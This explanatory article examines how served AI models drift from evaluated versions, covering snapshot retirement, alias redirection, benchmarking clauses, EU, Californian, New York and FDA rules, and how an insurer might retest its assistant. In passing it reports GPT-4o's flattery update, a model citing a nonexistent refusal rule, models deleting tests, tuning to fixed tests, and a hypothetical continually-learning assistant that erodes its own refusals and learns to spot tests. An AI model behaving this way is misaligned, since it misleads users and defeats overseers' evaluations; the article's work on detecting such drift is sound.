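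The auditor also can't determine which revision of OpenAI's usage policies governed the evaluated system's answers, because the policies apply to the whole service and not to particular snapshots. If a refusal score has changed, the model may have got worse at following the policy, or OpenAI may have changed what it wants the model to refuse.

The auditor could still run similar safety tests on the snapshot and compare the results, but only until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut down both `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The system card will remain online after that.

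### What a name and a hash can establish

An evaluation that records only a stable name, such as DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat`, doesn't identify which release it tested. `deepseek-chat` had ten documented releases in nineteen months, so the model behind the name changed about every two months on average. For a while, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` referred to the same model, because DeepSeek moved both to DeepSeek-V2.5 and kept the two names for compatibility.

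A reader who knows the date of a `deepseek-chat` test can use DeepSeek's changelog to look up which release the alias pointed to that day. Without the date, the alias could refer to any of ten releases.

Replicate offers the strongest link in the scorecard between published evaluations and served models. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can publish the hash with the results and a customer can later request exactly that version.

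According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hash lets an evaluator verify that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones. This holds only if Replicate runs the version it names, because the customer sees only the hash Replicate reports and can't compute it from the files on Replicate's machines. A hash protects well against confusion and accidental replacement, but a dishonest host could report the old hash while running something else.

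Even a truthfully reported hash covers only what is in the package, which excludes filters in front of the model, websites it retrieves and the chips it runs on. A hash would therefore not have revealed Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025.

A hash doesn't cover the other requests that a server processes at the same time. Kadadekar, in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts under different batch conditions. In a first test, 0.51% of safety labels changed, for instance from refusal to compliance, compared with 0.14% of capability labels. Checking the scoring greatly reduced the estimated rate, so the effect is probably small, but two runs with the same hash can still give different answers to a dangerous request.

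Version names are weaker evidence than hashes. *The name is not the model* compares two routes to a Gemini model that reported the same version. On one route, the model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in about one in ten refusals, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule. It never did so on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the caller can't tell which.

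The company that hosts a model can also make a difference. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Together discloses that it uses a compressed number format called MXFP4, but Groq doesn't disclose its format. Together is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes such details for each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the others could technically disclose them but choose not to, which is convincing for a fact as simple as a number format.

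### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached a similar result for seven model developers and six hosts. It checked their public documentation for three things: a version name for the evaluated model, a version name that customers can see in the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits earlier safety claims. None of the 13 companies met the full standard.

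Without the third item, a customer can know exactly which version the provider tested but not whether the results apply. If a provider tests a model in January and changes its safety filter in February, somebody has to decide whether the January results still apply.

The paper also reports four small tests of live services:

| Probe | What varied | Why it matters for an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
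| Safety redirection | The kind of answer to a risky request | A model can steer the user elsewhere without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss |
| DeepSeek V3 at several endpoints | Behaviour between endpoints | Results from one endpoint may not apply to another |
| One deployment in several languages | Behaviour between languages | Results in English may not apply to other languages |
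| Repeated requests over 30 days | Behaviour over time | Results from the first day may not apply on the last |

The language probe concerns a gap in evaluation coverage rather than version drift. A deployment that behaves differently in two languages may have done so since its launch, but an English-only evaluation never covered the other language. Similarly, the endpoints for DeepSeek V3 can differ from one another even if none of them has changed.

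Only the 30-day probe tests for drift. It used deterministic settings, but rounding and batching can still change an answer, so a different answer doesn't prove that the provider updated anything. According to the paper, nobody can cleanly attribute the variation in any of the four probes to a cause, because no public record ties the deployed system to an evaluated version.

Thirty days is also short. If updates arrived at random at the pace of `deepseek-chat`, about one every two months, the chance of at least one in a 30-day window would be $1-e^{-0.5}$, or about 40%. A month without an update would therefore be weak evidence that the model behind a name is stable. Log probability tracking can monitor an endpoint for much longer at little cost, but it doesn't connect the endpoint to an evaluation either.

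Deterministic probes are becoming harder to run on the newest models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the temperature setting and two related ones from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include them now return an error. Google deprecated the same three settings for Gemini in July. An auditor comparing these models across two dates has to collect many more answers to allow for random variation.

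### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

If providers can't prove that an evaluation still applies, outsiders could repeat it, but the terms of six of the nine providers in the scorecard may prohibit this. Cohere explicitly bars using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could extend to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

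These clauses differ in how much they restrict. A clause about competing products would probably not affect a hospital that tests a model before using it, because the hospital isn't building a competitor. The same clause could worry a university laboratory that trains its own models. The scorecard gives both kinds of clause the same score, so it probably overstates the obstacle at the five companies without an explicit ban.

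In the clearest known case of enforcement, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under its competing-product clause. According to Abraham and Bucknall, news reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. The case shows that a provider will use such a clause against a direct competitor, but it is weak evidence of how a provider would treat an academic auditor. Gao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues both tested commercial endpoints and published their findings.

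A clause can deter people even if it is never enforced. An auditor who depends on a provider's API for other work may avoid publishing an unwelcome result if the provider could cancel the account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, which could require open methods, non-commercial aims and notice to the provider.

### What happens when a snapshot retires

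A customer who uses a snapshot avoids new models only until the provider retires it. The three largest providers in the scorecard handle this differently:

| | Promised notice | Recent example | Requests after that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; previews may get about 2 weeks | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
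| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 | Go to a newer model, or fail, depending on the model |

OpenAI may give shorter notice of a model's shutdown when safety or compliance requires it. It emails customers who are actively using the model, lists the shutdown on its website, and includes the date in the API, where a program can check it. The API date is valuable for a company with dozens of applications, since emails can go to somebody who has left.

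OpenAI is giving only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A developer complained in a thread title on OpenAI's forum that this was "without required notice". In its list of shutdowns, OpenAI doesn't explain why these models get half the notice it promises for general models. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one of the affected snapshots, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for months without an alarm, but customers still have to replace it by January.

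Notices can also be unclear about which model names they cover. In *Deprecation notice*, another thread on the forum, a developer pointed out that OpenAI's list of shutdowns for 2026 included the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot it pointed to. The list also gave an October shutdown date for a preview model that had already stopped working in March. A customer using the dated snapshot couldn't tell from the list whether it would remain available.

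Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it is likely to retire each active model, usually a year after the model's release. This helps customers plan, but those who start using a model later have less time before that date. For Claude Opus 4.6, the date is 5 February 2027, so a customer who finishes testing it in early December 2026 can count on only about two months of use.

Anthropic has recently given close to the 60-day minimum notice before retiring a model, whereas it gave more than six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. It emails customers with active deployments on its own API and tells cloud-platform customers to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed an end date of 10 September, 143 days later.

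When a provider retires a model, customers may have to change their settings as well as the model name. Anthropic recommends that Sonnet 4.5 users move to Sonnet 5.5, which accepts only the default temperature. A customer who tested Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero therefore can't repeat the test on Sonnet 5.5 with the same settings.

### When the old name leads to a new model

Google sometimes redirects requests instead of letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it announced that requests to `gemini-3.7-flash` were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recommends specific model names like this one for most production applications.

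On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. Google warned of several incompatible changes, including new rules for tool calls and the removal of sampling settings.

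The next redirection is due on 15 December, when requests for `gemini-4-argon` will start going to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google gave two weeks' notice, and Argon will have been generally available for 63 days by then. Both models accept the same requests and have the same prices, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens for reasoning, which can make answers slower and more expensive.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples had tested Argon in October. With the redirection on 15 December, its customers would still get answers, but from a model the insurer had never tested. If Google switched Argon off instead, the assistant would stop answering and somebody would have to choose a replacement. Claims staff may prefer the redirection to an outage, but the person responsible for testing may not notice the change unless they read Google's notice or see a difference in the bill.

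Google names the old model, the new one and the date, so these redirections aren't silent updates in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. They do make a specific model name a less reliable way to identify one version, though Google never fully promised that it would be. Google Cloud, by contrast, states in documentation from spring 2026 that requests to a retired model typically return an error.

For its "latest" aliases, Google promises two weeks' notice only before a breaking change. Developers usually call a change breaking if existing requests stop working, so a new model that accepts every old request but gives worse medical advice might not count as breaking.

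Once a model is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat its evaluation or compare it directly with its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies, and says it retires models because its computing capacity is limited. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term, which would let it check old results itself, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

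### Why providers don't announce every change

Providers have understandable reasons to keep some changes quiet, and security is one of the better ones. If a provider discovers a prompt that defeats its safety filter, a detailed notice about the fix would show attackers what to try wherever the fix hasn't been deployed. Fixes can arrive late on some platforms, as Anthropic's routing fix did on Amazon Bedrock in 2025.

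This justifies withholding the details for a while, but not hiding that the filter changed. The provider could publish the date and the affected component immediately, then describe the fix once every platform has it. An attacker would gain little from the early notice, since anyone with a jailbreak will find out that it has stopped working by trying it. Customers would learn that their own refusal tests were out of date.

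Frequency is another reason. A large provider may adjust its servers many times a week, and customers would soon ignore an email about each adjustment. But a provider can keep a public record of frequent changes. Google's release notes for the Gemini API have entries on 13 different days between 2 November and 3 December 2026. Most of these entries announce new models and features, as do the entries in OpenAI's API changelog for 2, 4 and 5 November. Both companies could add serving changes to these pages.

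Providers can't always tell which changes matter, so a changelog limited to important changes can miss some that affect customers. It would have left out Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, which looked like routine maintenance. A complete log would have given customers something to check when their answers got worse that day. It would have to be machine-readable so that customers could search it without reading every entry. Only two of the nine providers publish machine-readable changelogs.

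During trials and gradual rollouts, two customers can be using different versions at the same moment, so the date in a log isn't enough to identify the system. The provider could instead label each answer with an identifier that changes whenever any part of the serving system changes. The identifier could be a meaningless string, which would reveal nothing about security fixes or trade secrets, and a customer's program could run its tests again whenever it received an unfamiliar one. If the system ran on several kinds of chip, a customer might receive several identifiers a day, so the provider would also have to publish which ones belonged to the same release.

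Some of the resistance has less to do with protecting users. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to oppose their proposed triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation because these would raise costs, expose companies to audits and limit their freedom to change models quietly. The cost argument deserves some weight, especially for small providers, which could not practically run a full safety evaluation after every adjustment. Recording that an adjustment took place would cost far less. The objection about freedom is weaker, because providers would lose only the freedom to change a product without telling the people who tested it.

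Customers would still have to trust the provider to report an identifier accurately, as they do with the model name in an API reply. They could use the identifier to decide when to retest, but proving that the served system is the one evaluated would require further evidence, for example from an independent auditor with access to both the test records and the production servers.

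## Rules on when a change requires re-evaluation or notice

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the US rules for medical software partly determine whether a provider must re-evaluate a model or publish a report after changing it. They differ most in who decides whether a change is big enough to require either. In California and New York, developers decide using criteria they write themselves, while a maker of medical software can get its planned changes and tests authorised beforehand. None of the four requires a provider to tell ordinary business customers about every change that could affect their results.

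### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems with high-risk uses and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and pricing life or health insurance, but not answering customers' questions about home insurance.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties.

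Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of software that screens job applicants could plan to retrain it every three months and set a limit on how far its error rates may change.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

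The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, along with the information they give to companies that build systems on the model. These models don't go through conformity assessments, so the definition of substantial modification doesn't fit them. In July 2025, European Commission guidelines addressed the narrower question of when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the modification has to take more than $10^{25}$. An insurer that fine-tuned the model on its old letters with $10^{20}$ operations would have used 1/100,000 of the threshold amount.

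Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give misaligned answers, but must have taken a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. The threshold also doesn't determine when the original provider should re-evaluate, because the guidelines treat the provider's own later training as part of the same model's life.

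The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, goes further for models with systemic risk (the most powerful ones). Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's large-scale risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further post-training and access to additional tools, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If such a change is deliberate, the provider must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing it. This rule covers far more changes than the compute threshold does, but the provider judges what is material, and the report goes to the AI Office, not to customers.

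### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). A system card can serve as the report.

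The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one would have to report it. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to explain how they decide which ones qualify.

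A large developer can also change its criteria. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework and justify the change, so it could apparently release an update under looser criteria before publishing them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the law doesn't require the department to propose a definition of "substantially modified".

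Even when a report is due, it may not contain what a customer needs. Every developer has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a means of contact. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law limits this term to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. A developer reporting on an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 wouldn't have to mention flattery, name the exact snapshot or compare it with the previous version.

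New York's rules are nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same phrase about substantially modified versions and also lets large developers set the criteria, though they must describe them "in detail". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

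The RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The office could use this power to clarify which modifications count, but it doesn't have to.

Under both laws, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for each later violation, down from $30 million in the original act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the act gives customers no right to sue over a missing report. It also places no duties on customers, because companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The insurer could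 therefore change its assistant's system prompt however often it liked without having to report it to New York.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but these reports wouldn't reveal most harmful changes. An unauthorised modification counts as an incident only if it alters the model's weights and results in death or injury. The unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 would have met neither condition.

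### Medical software and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Normally, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also given manufacturers the option of submitting a predetermined change control plan, which specifies future changes and their tests. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change within the plan then needs no further submission if the device remains safe and effective.

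FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts. Here is how they might look for a hypothetical program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays:

| Part of the plan | The manufacturer's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model once a year on new X-rays from the same types of scanner |
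| Modification protocol | Test it on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data; release it only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears at least 85% of other patients |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could improve results on one scanner and worsen them on another, so report the results for each scanner |

Suppose the retrained program finds 94% of collapsed lungs and clears 87% of other patients. The manufacturer can release it, record the change and update the labelling. If it finds only 91%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even if the previous version found 90%. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

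The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and these have to stay within the device's intended use. Teaching the program to diagnose pneumonia as well would probably require a new submission. Most changes to the plan itself probably would too, which prevents a manufacturer from lowering the 92% target after a disappointing test.

The guidance also recommends giving users more information than the state laws guarantee. It recommends that the labelling mention the plan and that the manufacturer describe the changes it has made, the device's current performance and how users will hear about updates.

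A developer in California similarly writes down in advance which changes count, but no authority has to approve its criteria, and the law sets no minimum test result. The medical approach can be stricter partly because it covers programs with one narrow purpose and a few error rates that matter, rather than general-purpose models with thousands of uses.

### Three changes under the four sets of rules

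Suppose a large developer makes three changes to a model trained with enough compute to meet all the compute thresholds. It post-trains the model a little more to make it friendlier, adds two sentences to the system prompt to shorten its answers, and lets its email connector send messages as well as read them, as Anthropic did with Claude's Microsoft 365 connector. Other companies use the model in a high-risk system in the EU and in a US medical device.

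| Rules | Small post-training update | New system prompt | Connector gains write tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk (in force for signatories) | Updated report if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Same test, but the code's application to prompts is unclear | Same test; the code mentions additional tools |
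| SB 53 (in force) | Report if the developer's criteria treat the change as substantial | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FDA rules (in force) | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | Same test | Same test; a new intended use would also require a submission |

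The post-training update is the only one of the three that clearly modifies the model, but it might not lead to a new public evaluation anywhere. The developer could reasonably consider it too small to be a substantial change in California and irrelevant to the large-scale risks covered by the EU code. OpenAI also expected users to notice little when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

A new system prompt is harder to classify. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model by its training, which a prompt doesn't alter. A developer could include prompt changes in its own criteria, but neither law requires it to. The rules for high-risk systems and medical devices handle prompt changes better because they apply to the whole product. They would cover a two-sentence prompt edit that makes a medical program leave out drug interactions, even though the weights are the same.

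The state laws are inconsistent about changes like the new write tools. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which a model can hardly do without tools. But the laws require developers to issue a new report for a new or modified model, and neither mentions adding tools to an existing one. The EU code does mention new tools, although permission to send an employee's email may be too small a change to affect systemic risk. That change could still be serious for the insurer, because customers' bank details might be emailed to the wrong person.

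If the device manufacturer calls the model through an alias, the developer can also switch the alias to a new version before the manufacturer has run any tests its plan requires for that change. The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for the device. To follow its plan, the manufacturer would need to call a snapshot instead, and have enough time to test the replacement before the developer retires the old one.

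### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Fully re-evaluate the model under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
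| Behavioural drift | A large enough shift in answers to a large set of prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Record the change in a log within a fixed period |

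One change can trigger several requirements. If a new system prompt makes the model refuse far fewer dangerous requests, the provider has to log the prompt and re-evaluate the model. If the prompt only shortens the answers, the provider has to log it and perhaps update the documentation. The need for re-evaluation depends mainly on the change's effect, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't exempt a provider.

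The proposal would have improved on existing rules in several cases described earlier. Its component trigger would have required a log entry for the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. A drift test with enough personal questions could have caught GPT-4o's flattery. But the component list leaves out the rest of the serving software, so the change that exposed Anthropic's compiler bug in August 2025 would have needed a log entry only if the drift test detected its effects.

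The scheme handles new write tools less well. They change tool access, so the provider has to log them, but they may not change any benchmark score. The scheme would then treat an assistant that can now delete a department's files the same as one with a reworded greeting. A better rule would require notice to administrators before an assistant gains any tool that can send, change or delete something, regardless of test results.

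Abraham and Bucknall also give no values for their thresholds, which they call illustrative, or for the length of the reporting period. With a period of 15 days, OpenAI could have released and withdrawn the GPT-4o update before an entry was due. Such a log would help people explain past problems, but users would have had no warning at the time.

### Tuning to the tests

Any fixed test gives providers a reason to do well on it, whether or not the model behaves well elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

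Secret prompts are more likely to detect widespread changes than rare ones. Suppose an update clearly alters the answers to 2% of ordinary requests, but the provider has tuned the model so that nothing changes on the public test. A regulator with 200 secret prompts, drawn at random from ordinary requests, has a 98% chance of including at least one affected request. If the update alters only 0.1% of requests, the chance falls to 18%. Rare cases, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis, may matter most, so the regulator should deliberately include more of them.

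When a regulator sends secret test prompts to the provider's own servers, the provider could save them and train on them, so each set is safest the first time it is used. But if the regulator uses fresh prompts for each test, it can't compare the new results with old ones, because a lower score might only mean the questions were harder. It has to run the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, which is possible only while the old version remains available. A rule that relies on fresh prompts would therefore also need to require providers to keep the old version available to evaluators for some time.

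The objection is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof that nothing changed. It is a weaker argument against having triggers at all, because a provider that now decides for itself which changes are substantial can already avoid a report without tuning its model.

### Too many log entries

The other objection is that the component trigger would make the insurer read entries that are nearly all trivial. Suppose a provider makes 20 component changes a week, or 1,040 a year, and ten of them matter to the insurer. An employee who spent two minutes on each entry would spend about 35 hours a year reading them.

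The other two triggers could help sort the log. The provider could run a drift test after each change and flag the entry if the answers shift. If the test caught nine of the ten important changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the insurer would have about 61 entries to read, which would take two hours. The important change it missed would still be in the log if something went wrong later.

This works only if the provider's test resembles the insurer's use. A general test may not detect a change that affects only answers about water damage, so the insurer also needs its own test. Changes to tools are easier to sort, because a program can find every entry that adds a tool for sending or deleting.

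The number of entries is therefore a reason to rank them, but it doesn't justify leaving any out.

### Systems that never stop learning

All of these rules become harder to apply if a model has no separate versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that learn continually, meaning their weights change as people use them. This differs from ChatGPT's memory, which only adds stored facts to the model's input. A user can delete those facts, but nobody can reliably remove a single learned habit from a model's weights.

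The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. It initially refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, many of them truthfully, so the assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually satisfies the user. After thousands of such conversations it refuses much less often, although nobody attacked it and no engineer released an update. Safety training is especially vulnerable to this because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learns.

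SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report by the time a developer deploys a substantially modified version. Suppose an assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests when it passes its evaluation, and the rate then falls by 0.05 percentage points a day. After 180 days it refuses 89%, but no single day's change would look substantial, so none would trigger a report.

One response in the essay is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its evaluated state before someone has to evaluate it again. The choice of comparison is crucial. Let $r_t$ be the refusal rate on day $t$, in per cent, and suppose the limit is three points. A rule that compares each week with the week before requires a new evaluation when

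$$|r_t - r_{t-7}| > 3$$

The weekly change is only 0.35 points, so this never happens. A rule that compares each day with the original evaluation uses

$$|r_t - r_0| > 3$$

and the assistant exceeds the limit just after day 60. The same applies to ordinary updates. A provider could release ten small updates that each stay below a threshold and together go far beyond it, unless the rule compares each one with the last version that someone fully evaluated.

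In the US, manufacturers can get many new medical devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a predetermined plan, the U.S. Code requires a comparison with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. Planned changes to one device therefore can't gradually lower the standard for later devices, unless the FDA has reviewed the changed device in a later submission.

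A model that learns from every conversation may also learn from its tests, so frequent testing could make it better at passing them without making it safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and discarding it afterwards. But the original might still learn from ordinary use to recognise questions that sound like a test.

The essay also suggests logging what a model learns, keeping the parts that learn separate from those responsible for safety, and giving regulators a continuous view of the model's behaviour. It doesn't present any of these ideas as fully developed. Its view in January 2026 was that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, so there is time to develop the ideas.

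The AI Act and the FDA's guidance both address continual learning by letting the maker set limits in advance. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define the range within which the software may change itself. It also asks whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. For the X-ray program, a manufacturer could set a minimum detection rate and have the software return to its last good version if detection falls below that rate. A general assistant would need limits for flattery, refusals, coding, medical advice and many other things, including problems that nobody has thought of yet. If it learned separately from each customer, someone would also have to check every customer's copy against those limits.

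## Retesting after an update: a worked example

No law guarantees customers a fresh evaluation after every change, so an organisation must decide for itself when its old results no longer apply. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has an assistant that reads customers' email, drafts replies and sends them once a claims handler approves. The insurer tested it in March. In November, the model's provider releases a new snapshot and announces that it will retire the old one in 60 days. That same week, the company that runs the email connector adds two write tools. The insurer's numbers in this example are invented.

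### What the insurer needs from March

A list of the model, prompt and settings isn't enough for a good comparison in November. The insurer also needs these records:

| Kept from March | Use in November |
| --- | --- |
| All 500 test cases, numbered, with the rule for passing each | Both versions get exactly the same cases |
| Every answer and tool call, not only the scores | Staff can see which cases changed and grade the old answers again |
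| The automated grader's model identifier and instructions, plus 100 answers that people graded | The insurer can tell whether the grader has changed |
| The connector's tool definitions, scopes and approval settings | A program can list every difference |
| The results that would block a release, and who may allow an exception | Nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores |

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls limits like those in the last row a production contract. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every JSON file correctly and produce no security violations. The insurer's contract requires its assistant to pass at least 90% of all cases, including all 40 that test whether it asks before sending. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and the insurer has little more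 to base its own on. But it can at least choose them before it has a new version it wants to release.

### What prompts a retest, and how large it should be

*Version Drift* warns that a monthly rerun can become paperwork, and recommends combining scheduled checks with tests after specific changes. The insurer matches the test to the change:

| Change | What the insurer reruns |
| --- | --- |
| New snapshot, or an alias that points to a new model | All 500 cases and 100 new ones, several times each |
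| New system prompt or safety filter | All 500 cases once, then repeats wherever results moved |
| New document search or new policy wordings | Cases that depend on documents |
| New tool, changed definition or new scope | The connector comparison and every case involving an action |
| New grader | No new answers; the new grader marks the stored ones |
| Unexplained complaints, or an alarm from endpoint monitoring | The 100 most important cases first |

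A legal duty to re-evaluate may add to this list, but any of these changes can break the assistant without meeting a legal threshold.

Document search belongs on the list of things to retest, even when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced an older keyword search with a neural one called BGE. The old search had found a relevant passage for 6,484 questions. The new search found none for 143 of those. The model had answered only 24 of the 143 correctly with the old search, and it got all 24 wrong with the new one.

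The 500 cases stay the same for every update so that the results are comparable. The 100 new ones come from recent email and cover situations that nobody thought of in March. *Version Drift* and Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, both recommend combining a fixed set with a fresh one. Each update needs a retest, even if the results after the previous one were good. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) checked whether Claude models kept the small tests that programmers write into Python documentation. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them.

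The right number of cases depends on how small a shift the insurer wants to detect and on how many results change between versions. If a share $c$ of the results changes, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ in the pass rate, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$N \approx \frac{7.8\,c}{\delta^2}$$

If 8% of results change, 500 cases can detect a shift of about 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 6,200.

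For assistants that carry out long tasks, so many runs can be too expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, one retest would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj proposes sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and reduced the number of runs by 78% in experiments. It can also return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a fail. The insurer's replies are short and cost about two cents each, so three runs of 500 cases on two versions cost $60, far less than it will spend on the people who read the results.

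Another way to save money is to drop cases whose results never change. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 benchmark questions and found 5,604 whose result was the same every time. The remaining questions included 86% of the changes caused by one compressed version of the model and 89% of those caused by another. This method works well for measuring small losses of accuracy, but it would be a serious mistake for the insurer. The 40 cases on asking before sending passed every time in March, so they would be among the first dropped.

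### The same 500 cases on both versions

The insurer first tests the new snapshot with the old connector tools, so that only the model differs. The old snapshot passes 460 cases and the new one 470:

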